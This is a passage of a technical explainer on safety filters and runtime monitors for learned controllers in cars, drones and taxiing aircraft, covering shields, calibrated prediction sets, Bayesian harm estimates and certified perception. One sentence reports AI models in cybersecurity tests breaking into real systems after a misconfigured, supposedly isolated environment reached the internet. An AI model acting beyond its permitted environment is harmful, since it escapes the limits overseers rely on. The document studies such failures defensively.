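The counterexample has five states. A robot starts in a corridor and ends up in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In either room it can act carefully, which is always safe, or recklessly, which always causes a crash. The other two states are "finished" and "crashed". The probability of a crash must be at most 50%.

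A controller that is reckless in only one of the two rooms meets the requirement, but one that is reckless in both always crashes. Suppose the robot is in room 1 and the controller proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a controller that may be reckless only in room 1 and therefore safe enough. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the reckless action in room 2, which interferes with a controller that is reckless only there. The right decision depends on what the controller would have done in the other room, which the shield cannot observe.

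When the limit is zero, the shield can check each room separately, because a reckless action in either one breaks the requirement.

Designers therefore have to give up either guaranteed safety or some permissiveness. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in situations it has not seen. It never blocks a controller that meets the requirement, but in the example it allows recklessness in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour and does not allow recklessness in either room. It is always safe, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield.

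A third kind of shield, which Heck and colleagues call saturated, is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further controller. One such shield might allow recklessness in room 1 and never in room 2. They build toward saturated shields step by step from records of past runs, adding a permission only if the worst controller the shield would then allow still meets the risk limit. In the slippery corridor where the classical shield allowed 2% of a goal-driven agent's actions, a shield built this way during operation allowed 20% with a risk limit of 10%, and 94% with a limit of 20%.

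Such a shield must add permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, it would permit recklessness in whichever room the robot entered, 1 or 2, and the robot would always crash.

### Independent errors and bursts

Suppose one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows the braking filter a clear road. At two readings a second, the filter takes 7,200 an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is

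1 − 0.9999⁷²⁰⁰ ≈ 51%

If the same errors instead come in bursts of 100, for example because low sun blinds the camera for 50 seconds, a burst starts about once in a million readings. The chance of a burst starting in a given hour is then about 0.7%. In both cases the filter gets an average of 0.72 bad readings an hour.

Which pattern is worse depends on how many errors the filter can survive. At 20 m/s, one false reading lets the car accelerate for half a second, which uses up 14.35 m of margin. A designer can allow for this by assuming two half-seconds of full acceleration before the car brakes. The threshold then rises from 54.35 m to

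10.25 + 10.75 + 22²/10 = 69.4 m

and the car can survive one false reading on its way to the obstacle. With independent errors, two false readings in a row occur about once in 14,000 hours. With bursts they occur about once in 139 hours, and extra margin is no remedy, because the car would travel more than a kilometre before the burst ended. If a single error is enough to cause a crash, bursts are the better pattern, because they leave most hours free of errors. Once the filter can survive single errors, bursts are far more dangerous.

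An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish the two patterns, since the network is right 99.99% of the time in both. Engineers have to test the network on sequences of images and record how long the errors last.

The results for the taxiing aircraft also depend on this. Two right turns in a row from the start take the aircraft past its heading limit. If the network's estimates are independent, the chance of this is about 1%. If glare made the network output "middle, pointing left" for every image, the two turns would be certain.

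The model of the guard has the same weakness, because it treats every new image as an independent draw. The model aborts the run after ten rejections in a row, which would have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, if the draws were independent. But an image taken a moment later in the same glare will probably be rejected too, so the real system would abort much more often than the model predicts.

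### Combining proofs with test results

The evidence for a real vehicle is usually a mixture of proofs, tests and manufacturers' specifications. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines all three using assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract has a lower bound p on the probability that it holds throughout a run, and a confidence c in that bound. A proof gives p = 1 and c = 1. For simulations, p depends on how many runs satisfied the contract. For a manufacturer's specification, the user enters both numbers as an assumption.

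When the tool composes two contracts, the result has

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1, c = c₁c₂

The formula for p adds the two chances of failure, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. This assumes the worst case, in which the two failures never happen in the same run, so the bound is valid however the failures are related. With ten contracts at 99% each, the chance that all of them hold is at least 90%. With a hundred, the bound falls to zero, although the chance would be 37% if the failures were independent.

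The formula for c assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which may be untrue if two contracts are tested on the same simulated runs. The assumption makes little difference to the result when confidence is high. For two contracts at 99.9% confidence each, the formula gives about 99.8%. Adding the two chances of error, which doesn't require independence, gives at most a 0.2% chance of error, or at least 99.8% confidence.

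Each simulated run counts as one trial, so the statistics remain valid even if errors within a run come in bursts, as long as the runs are independent of each other.

In the main example, an emergency braking system uses the median of three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned component and no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is within the guaranteed error whatever the camera reports. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed this part of the argument. The two conditions held in 35% of the simulated situations, so the whole testing budget could go to the other 65%.

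After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Tests that ignored the manufacturers' guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the lower bound was 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with the tests that ignored the guarantees.

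These gains depend on trusting the manufacturers. The results apply to simulated vehicles, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between the simulator and the real world to future work. The bounds are also modest for a safety system. Engineers would need 6.9 million runs without a failure to show by simulation alone, at 99.9% confidence, that a contract holds with a probability of 99.9999%. A proof that covers half of all situations would halve that number.

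## Learned predictors of what will happen next

The braking proofs needed very little forecasting, because the obstacle either stood still or stayed below a known speed. On a street with pedestrians and other drivers, the safety of an action depends on where they will be several seconds later. Many systems therefore include a learned predictor, which might output a pedestrian's expected position at each of the next 20 time steps. The filter rejects a proposed action if the car's path would come too close to these positions.

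The pedestrian won't follow the forecast exactly, so a proof can't assume that the forecast is exact. The proof needs a set of possible futures that includes the real one, and the filter must keep the car clear of the pedestrian in all of them. Suppose the set allows the pedestrian to be up to r metres from each predicted position, and the car must stay at least d metres from the pedestrian. If the car stays at least d + r metres from every predicted position, it will stay at least d metres from the pedestrian as long as the pedestrian stays inside the set.

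### Every possible future or a calibrated set

One choice is to include every future that physics permits. In the earlier example, an obstacle moving at a brisk walking pace could cover 9.4 m before the car stopped. Any pedestrian within 9.4 m of the car's path could therefore be on it by then, so the car has to slow down for all of them, including people at a bus stop. In return, the proof needs no data about pedestrians except their top speed, and it holds however they react to the car.

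The other choice is to calibrate the set with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the predictor predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking along the pavement, 3 m from the car's path, and calibration gives a 95% bound of 1.5 m on the largest error during an encounter. The set then ends 1.5 m short of the car's path, so the car may drive on.

This proves less, because the pedestrian is only guaranteed to stay inside the set with a probability of at least 95%. In 100 encounters, up to five people on average may leave their sets. Most of them will not step in front of the car, but we can't tell from the guarantee how many will. Requiring a higher percentage makes the calibrated set more like the physical one. If one pedestrian in 1,000 steps into the road without warning, a set that covers 99.95% of encounters has to include the road, and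 the car must again slow down for everybody.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes a similar trade-off among existing planners. Planners that assume the worst about other people's reactions can guarantee safety but tend to be overcautious, while those that predict the reactions work better in practice but don't guarantee safety.

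### How many runs a set needs

The simplest way to cover all 20 steps of a forecast with 95% probability is a union bound, which adds up the chances of failure at each step. Each step may therefore fail with a probability of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives the standard rule for setting the threshold. The errors from K calibration runs are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the permitted chance of failure. If that rank is larger than K, the threshold is infinite. With ε = 0.0025, a finite threshold requires (K + 1) × 0.0025 ≥ 1, so engineers need at least 399 runs. With exactly 399, the threshold at each step is the largest error at that step in any calibration run.

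Engineers can instead calibrate on the largest error in each run, as with whole test drives. Then 19 runs are enough for a finite 95% bound. But errors usually grow with time, so a radius large enough for the last step is far too large for the first. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, therefore divide each error by a constant for its step before taking the maximum. Well-chosen constants give a small radius for the near future and a larger one for later.

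### Forecasting the machine's own motion

A filter also has to forecast what the machine itself will do. The earlier proofs mostly used equations of motion for this. Where no reliable equations exist, engineers can train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast by another step, but errors accumulate.

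Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, put calibrated error bounds around such a forecast and check whether any state within them is unsafe. They use this method to train and verify controllers, but a filter could apply the same check to a proposed action followed by the fallback. They calibrate on 1,000 runs for 90% coverage, then repeat the check from 2,000 new starting states. If every start passes, their theorem gives a probability of safety of at least

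(1 − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 83%

The 0.030 is an allowance for the limited number of starts, and the 0.95 is the confidence in that allowance. Even a perfect controller can't get a better guarantee with these settings.

The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from each individual starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides that coverage only on average over all starting states. Adding the two chances of failure avoids this assumption. At most 3% of starts would fail the check, and the real motion leaves the bounds in at most 10% of runs, so at least 87% of runs are safe. The 95% confidence then has to be stated separately.

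Ma and colleagues used this check to train controllers to balance a pole on a cart. The controllers kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five methods they were compared with gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Ma and colleagues also tried both ways of covering a whole forecast, the union bound and the whole-run score. The two mostly gave the same results, though the union bound did better for one simulated drone.

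### The filter changes the behaviour it was calibrated on

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the later runs are exchangeable. A filter can break this assumption simply by working, because it changes how the car drives and people react to how the car drives. With a car and a pedestrian, this can happen as follows:

1. Engineers record pedestrians near a car that drives slowly and keeps well away from them. People take little notice and walk straight on, as the predictor expects. The 95% bound on the forecast error is 0.5 m.
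2. The engineers build this radius into the filter. The car may now pass closer and faster than it did in the recordings.
3. Pedestrians notice the difference. Some step back and others hurry across, so far more than 5% of them leave the predicted set.
4. The engineers recalibrate on new recordings, and the radius rises to 1.2 m. The car now brakes earlier. Pedestrians learn that it gives way and start crossing in front of it, which neither set of recordings shows.

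Each calibration describes how people behaved around the previous version of the car. The reasoning is circular, like the contracts for the filter and the brakes, because the filter is safe if the prediction set covers the pedestrians, and the set covers them if the filter doesn't change the car's behaviour.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated such a case, using a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close and a predictor that deliberately leaves out this reaction. They calibrated a radius of 0.54 for 90% coverage. When the car drove with this radius, nearly every simulated pedestrian left the set, so coverage fell to almost zero. When they recalibrated after each change, coverage was again close to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stopped changing.

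Calibrated sets can also be much too large. Binny and Dixit simulated two vehicles that had to get past each other, one of which used such sets to predict the other's positions. Up to 15% of those positions were allowed to fall outside the sets, but only 0.3% did, and the vehicle using the sets sometimes got stuck. When three vehicles all used calibrated sets, 40.4% of positions fell outside them, although the target was 10%.

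### Repairs that give coverage at every deployment

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct the radius before the car drives with it. They assume that a change in the car's plan can shift the pedestrian's path by at most β times the size of the change. If q is the radius calibrated under the old plan, the new radius must be at least q plus β times the change in the plan. But the new plan itself depends on the new radius. They therefore also assume that the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. With κ = βL, the new radius r′ must satisfy

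r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where r is the old radius. If q is no larger than r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, let the old radius be 2 m, the newly calibrated one 0.8 m and κ = 0.25. The new radius is then 1.04 m. It has shrunk by 0.96 m, which can increase the forecast errors by at most 0.24 m, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04.

The first radius must be safe without any calibration. It can come from the physical limits, and each round of data can then shrink it. As in the sound circular proofs, the argument works because it starts from a safe radius and each step relies only on the one before.

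The method therefore gives a guarantee for every update, which in the experiments was at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data. Requiring that confidence makes the radius a little larger. With 1,000 runs, the method uses the 939th smallest error, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st. The confidence applies to each update separately. After 20 updates, the 5% chances of a bad calibration add up to 100%, so a union bound no longer gives any assurance that all 20 calibrations were good.

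In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout. The theory guarantees that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3 and there is enough data. In a second test, a small drone flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates. κ was 0.6 in this test, so the theory guaranteed coverage but not convergence. The test is weak evidence about safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and none of the methods caused one.

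The assumption about β is hard to defend when the filter has to predict people, because people make decisions. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is doing less than 30 km/h and waits otherwise. A tiny change in the car's speed can then change the pedestrian's path by several metres, and no reasonable β covers that. The theorem also applies only to plans fixed before each run, whereas most filters respond to what the pedestrian does during the run.

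Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extended the method to teams of robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each robot's filter keeps a margin for errors in a learned model of the robot's acceleration, and changing one robot's margin can affect the whole team. Because errors within a team are related, a whole mission counts as one calibration run. They simulated ground robots and drones moving in formation around obstacles. Coverage stayed above 90% when updates to the margins allowed for the team's reactions, but fell below the target after the first update when they did not. When each robot allowed only for changes in its own margin, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update.

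Engineers can also stop changing the filter and test the finished version. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a network that estimates how safe each state is if the fallback takes over. They use calibration data to correct the network's overestimates of safety, and switch to the fallback when the corrected estimate reaches zero. They acknowledge that the new switching rule may lead the system into different states from those in the calibration data, so they certify the final system on fresh runs from random starting states. This method requires no bound on anyone's reactions, but every later change to the filter requires new runs.

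The surroundings can also change for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as heavier traffic. Rahaman and colleagues assume that some measurable quantity reflects the change. In their simulation, this is the average sideways speed of the other vehicles. A generative network produces synthetic forecast errors to match the measured value. The planner calibrates on these errors and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real ones. The plan then has at least a 90% chance of staying safe in each deployment, if this difference stays within its bound and the planner can always find a plan that avoids the whole set.

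They trained the network on five simulated environments and tested the planner on those and five others. With the extra margin, coverage met the 90% target in all ten. Without it, the car sometimes collided when it could not revise its plan on the way. For an environment without data, they have to estimate the bound from the most similar environments. They leave changes that occur when other agents react to the car for future work.

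### Repairs that work eventually or on average

Binny and Dixit recalibrate and redeploy repeatedly until the radius stops changing. At that point, the calibration data come from the same filter that is in use, so the usual guarantee holds again. They prove that the process converges if each round brings any two possible patterns of behaviour closer together. This requires the radius's sensitivity to behaviour, multiplied by behaviour's sensitivity to the radius, to be below 1. The rounds before convergence have no guarantee.

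They divided 1,000 calibration runs into four rounds of 250. With two vehicles, the share of successful runs rose from 90.5% with a single calibration to 96.5%, and 12.4% of positions fell outside the sets, less than the permitted 15%. With three vehicles, 11.0% fell outside, slightly more than the target of 10%, and the success rate was 87.5%, one percentage point lower than with a single calibration. The sets also began to change again when the process continued. Either the condition for convergence did not hold or 250 runs were too few to keep the threshold steady. Retraining the predictor in every round worked better, with 7.1% of positions falling outside, 97% of runs succeeding and no collisions.

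Another approach adjusts the filter's threshold while the system runs. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) start from a network that estimates how safe a proposed action is. After each action, they compare that estimate with a new one based on the state that followed. If the new estimate is lower by more than a set margin, they count an error. In one experiment, the target error rate was 20%. The margin was set using a second rate, which fell by 4 percentage points after each error and rose by 1 point after each step without one. Lowering this rate tends to widen the margin. The rises and falls cancel out when one step in five is an error, which matches the target.

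This guarantee assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it holds however pedestrians react. But it holds only on average over time. If the rate starts at 20%, the average error rate after 1,000 steps lies within 1.7 percentage points of the target. After 20 steps, the bound is 85 points, which is too wide to be useful. Even over a long run, all the errors may occur in the busiest minutes. The errors are also measured against the network's own later estimates, which may be wrong too. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

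The method was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals without hitting anything. By the network's own estimate, the unfiltered car was in an unsafe state for 287 of 1,000 steps on average. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the strictest adaptive threshold reduced it to 20. The number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest adaptive one.

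### Predicting harm directly

A predictor can also estimate the probability that an action causes harm, without forecasting anyone's path. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a filter could use such estimates safely. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, each of which assigns a probability of harm to every action in every situation. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates that probability as observations come in.

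The obvious estimate of harm, an average over all hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities, can hide a serious risk. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, people at a crossing cannot see the car coming and driving on has a 60% chance of causing harm. If this hypothesis has a probability of 0.1% and all the others predict no harm, the average is 0.06%. A filter with a limit of 1% would let the car drive on, even if this hypothesis is true.

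The cautious rule is to keep every hypothesis whose probability is above a cut-off and reject the action if the predicted harm under any of them exceeds the limit. With a cut-off of 0.05%, the filter in the example uses the 60% estimate and stops the car. The rule is valid as long as the true hypothesis stays above the cut-off, which can be ensured with high probability.

Let w be the current probability of the true hypothesis and w₀ its prior probability. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true hypothesis and m(z) is the weighted average over all hypotheses. The inverse, 1/w, is therefore multiplied by m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of this factor is

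Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

So 1/w does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a positive quantity ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δw₀. If the true hypothesis starts at 1% and δ is 5%, this cut-off is 0.05%, as in the example. With the same probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining hypotheses is an upper bound on the true probability of harm at all times.

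The observations don't have to be exchangeable, and they may depend on what the filter did earlier. The bound can therefore hold even when the car and the pedestrian react to each other, but only if one of the hypotheses considered is true, which requires it to describe how people react to the car. This condition is the hardest to meet. If every hypothesis leaves out that reaction, as the predictor in the pedestrian simulation did, more data will favour the least inaccurate hypothesis, and the bound can fail while the filter's estimates look more and more certain.

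A larger collection of hypotheses is more likely to contain the truth, but it makes the filter more cautious. With a million equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, the cut-off is one in 20 million. Every hypothesis starts above it, so a single one that predicts too high a risk is enough to block an action. The filter becomes more permissive only as observations rule hypotheses out. The risk limit applies to each action separately, so the total risk can grow with the number of actions. With a limit of 0.01%, a car that makes 7,200 decisions an hour may accumulate a risk of up to 72% in an hour.

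Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule for independent observations from a fixed source. The filter finds the hypothesis with the largest product of current probability and predicted harm, and uses that hypothesis's estimate of harm. Once the true hypothesis is the most probable one, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem does not establish how many observations that takes.

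They tested their rules on a simulated slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The filters reduced explosions but also winnings. The collection of hypotheses included the machine's true settings and was small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Neither condition is realistic for a street, where a network would have to approximate the probabilities and search for the alarming hypotheses. The proof does not cover errors in either step.

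Bengio and colleagues developed the idea further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

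## Checking at run time whether the assumptions hold

The braking filter's contract has seven conditions, and engineers can't verify all of them before the car leaves the factory, because the road may be dry on one trip and wet on the next. The car can instead check a condition while driving and switch to a safer behavior if the condition fails. ModelPlex derives run-time checks on the controller's actions, whereas an assumption monitor checks the surroundings. With a monitor, a contract (A, G) also covers the case where A fails, because the component then raises an alarm.

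Someone has to write an assumption down before anyone can monitor it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* labels 423 assumptions from 104 papers by subject, and only 8.5% of the labels concern sensing or perception. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems. The company had assumed that the test environment was isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and the false assumption went unchecked.

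### From a contract to a monitor

In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) build a monitor for a small program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. The program's contract assumes that each line of input holds a time, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and that the times never decrease.

The monitor sits inside the program, which doesn't read the raw text itself. A standard library turns the text into numbers and may drop parts of it, such as line breaks. The monitor's view of the input therefore differs from the contract's, and its alarms might not match real violations. Sokolsky and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

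1. Go through the program's code and replace each instruction that reads input with a step labelled by the type of number it returns. This gives a state machine that expects one whole number and two decimals, over and over.
2. Add the conditions on the values by hand, such as the ranges and the order of the times. The monitor raises an alarm when a value breaks one of them.
3. Make a copy of the state machine and add the library's effects. If the library skips line breaks, for example, the copy must allow a line break before any number.
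4. Check that this copy accepts every input that the contract allows.

The last step proves that valid input never triggers an alarm, so every alarm means a real violation. The reverse isn't true, because the monitor can miss violations. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program, one that reads number by number and one that reads a whole line and uses its first three numbers:

| Change in the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
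|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds an altitude to each point | wrong values, which soon trigger alarms | correct result |
| The line breaks disappear | correct result | wrong result and no alarm |

In the last case, the program treats the whole journey as one line and reads only the first point. If the input ended with the number of points, the monitor could detect that some were missing. Engineers can calculate which invalid inputs a monitor accepts, but it is harder to tell which of those do damage.

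The monitor can easily check the braking filter's timing condition, which requires that no more than half a second has passed since the last decision. Missing measurements are also easy to count, and *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* cites a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m in a row. But the monitor can't establish by counting that the measured gap is the true one, because that depends on something outside the software.

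### Estimating the probability that the assumptions hold

A monitor that cannot observe an assumption directly may still be able to estimate the probability that it holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines several such estimates into one. For example, if one monitor gives a 95% probability that the brakes are strong enough and another gives a 90% probability that the measured gap is accurate, multiplying them gives an 85.5% probability that both assumptions hold.

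The monitors have to be calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 90%. The product also needs some conditions to be valid:

- A proof shows that the system is safe whenever both assumptions hold.
- Among cases with the same product, whether one assumption holds tells us nothing about the other.
- Each monitor's output already contains everything the product could reveal about its assumption.

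Under these conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues bound how far the product can overstate safety. A product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them, so if the product is x, each monitor reports at least x. If neither monitor is ever off by more than e, each assumption holds with probability at least x − e, and both hold with probability at least (x − e)². For x = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this lower bound is about 72%.

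Assumptions about a car often fail together. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and rain always weakens the brakes and blurs the camera. The assumptions that the brakes and the camera work normally then hold together 90% of the time, but multiplying their separate 90% probabilities gives 81%, which is too cautious. Treating the failures as independent is dangerous when safety requires only one of two sensors to work. If each sensor works 90% of the time, independence would give a 99% chance that at least one works, but if rain disables both, the chance is 90%.

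Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on the underpowered car in the valley and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each case, one monitor checked whether the system was in a state covered by the proof, and the other checked whether recent observations fitted the model of its motion. The table compares the monitors' confidence with how often the system was safe. "Worst excess" is the largest amount by which confidence exceeded the share of safe outcomes in any of ten groups of predictions.

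| | Car: average error | Car: worst excess | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Formula fitted to joint data | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The weighted average does badly because a high number can offset a low one. The fitted formula does best, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together. The product still overstated safety by 18 percentage points in its worst group. When Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily, the overstatement disappeared for the underwater vehicle, but the average error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the overstatement hardly changed. They suggest using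 such estimates as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

### Rejecting doubtful images

TaxiNet's guard rejects doubtful images. To build it, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 5,554 images and looked for patterns of internal values that occurred only when the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5°. One pattern, made up of eight comparisons, matched 755 images.

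In the main test, 9,125 of 11,108 images passed the guard. The network placed the aircraft in the correct strip for 65.8% of those images, compared with 62.4% of all images, and got the heading right for 76%, compared with 70%. The guard is coarse. According to the published counts, it removed about a third of the images with wrong headings, and 42% of the images it rejected had a correct heading, though some of those may have had a large error in position.

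The guard has a larger effect on the whole system than these figures show. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives a 1.7% chance of exceeding the heading limit within three moves without the guard, and 0.8% with it. The chance of leaving the taxiway also falls by more than half, because the most likely way off requires three bad commands in a row. The guard makes these commands 11%, 25% and 35% less likely, and the reductions compound.

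The guard can only recognise patterns that appeared in its data. Other detectors try to flag any input that differs from the training data, but there are mathematical limits on how well they can work. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a detector that trains only on ordinary inputs and must then recognise unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs look like.

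They prove that this is impossible in general. One reason is that ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. An image that seems to show an empty road may come from an ordinary drive or from one where glare hides an obstacle. The best response to the image depends on how common such glare is, but the training data are the same whether it is common or rare, so no algorithm can be right in both cases.

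Even without overlap, the task is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that a realistic amount of data may still be far too little. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, for example for images that clearly differ from the training data in content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the required amount of data vary from case to case.

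Even a perfect detector of unusual images would not show whether the filter's assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that an unusual image of a stop sign may or may not affect a guarantee against collisions. Conversely, TaxiNet got nearly a third of the headings wrong on images its developers considered representative.

### Making the controller supply the evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives most of the monitoring work to the untrusted controller. The goal is a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary and still prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. An ordinary monitor for a car can hardly do all of this, because it needs complex perception to tell dangers from harmless clutter. For example, a laser scanner picks up reflections from snowflakes, so a simple monitor that counts nearby reflections will either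 brake for a snow shower or ignore a motorcycle.

In certified control, the controller has to submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains a selection of scanner points, which the scanner has signed so that the controller cannot alter them. A small checker then tests whether:

- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach all the edges of the lane's cross-section;
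- neighbouring points are no further apart than a set maximum.

A laser beam that returns from beyond the stopping distance has hit nothing within that distance. Any obstacle wider and taller than the maximum spacing would have blocked at least one beam, so a valid certificate rules out such an obstacle within the stopping distance.

The controller may use any algorithm to choose the points. It can leave out the snowflakes, because the remaining points are usually dense enough. If it wrongly leaves out a branch, the checker finds a hole in the certificate and rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues confirmed both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. Their checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. They proved the checker's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to confirm the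 geometric argument for up to 100 points.

This would prevent the braking car's crash at a measured gap of 55 m. The network could still mistake a 50 m gap for 55 m, but to accelerate while travelling at 20 m/s, the controller would need signed points from beyond 54.35 m across the whole lane, and the obstacle at 50 m would block them.

The guarantee depends on the spacing of the beams. If a scanner's rows are 1° apart, they are 0.95 m apart at 54.35 m, so an obstacle shorter than that could fit between them. The checker also treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. If a bug in the controller produces a bad certificate, the car brakes even if the road is clear.

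*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) extends the certificate to scenes with several moving objects. It adds checks that the points assigned to one object lie close together and move at similar speeds. In a simulation based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the checker found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. The checks do not yet allow for noise in the scanner's measurements.

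### What the monitor can observe

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some verified properties cannot be monitored directly because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour. The true gap is such a hidden state, so a moving car cannot check its perception contract directly.

The monitor can still check whether the estimates are consistent with each other. At a steady 20 m/s, the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 10 m every half-second. If two readings half a second apart are 60 m and 55 m, at least one must be wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm. But if the sensor always reads 5 m too far, true gaps of 60, 50 and 40 m appear as 65, 55 and 45 m. These readings also fall by 10 m each time, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the reading of 55 m lets the car accelerate into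 the obstacle.

A monitor that uses the same camera as the filter can fail along with it. If the camera keeps showing an empty road when there is an obstacle ahead, its readings are consistent but wrong. A radar could reveal both this failure and the constant 5 m error. If each sensor misses an obstacle in one reading out of 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss it in one out of a million. But if heavy snow blinds both sensors in one reading out of 10,000, joint failures are about 100 times as common. With certified control, the proof no longer depends on the perception software, but it still depends on the scanner. The scanner's signature proves where a point came from, but not that the measurement is correct.

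### Late alarms

Some failed assumptions can be detected only when it is too late to act. A monitor can measure whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but only while the car is braking hard. In the wet-road example, the car was already about 10 m short of the distance it needed when the filter began to brake, so even an instant alarm could not have prevented the crash. The car needs an earlier warning, for example from a rain sensor or a brief brake test on a clear stretch of road.

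Many monitors also need several observations before they can raise an alarm. The motion monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested used the latest six observations for the car in the valley and the latest four for the underwater vehicle. Suppose the braking car's monitor needs six wrong readings in a row, and the sixth comes 2.5 s after the first. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s when the errors begin and accelerates fully until the alarm, it covers 56.25 m, reaches 25 m/s and then needs another 62.5 m to stop. The alarm therefore prevents a collision only if the gap was more than 118.75 m when the errors began.

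A faster monitor raises more false alarms. If the car stops after one suspicious reading, and one good reading in 10,000 looks suspicious, it makes an unnecessary emergency stop about every 1.4 hours. Requiring two suspicious readings in a row makes such stops very rare if the errors are independent, but delays every genuine alarm by half a second. Engineers can choose the threshold by testing, but Zheng and colleagues stress that this gives no formal guarantee.

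### The fallback's own assumptions

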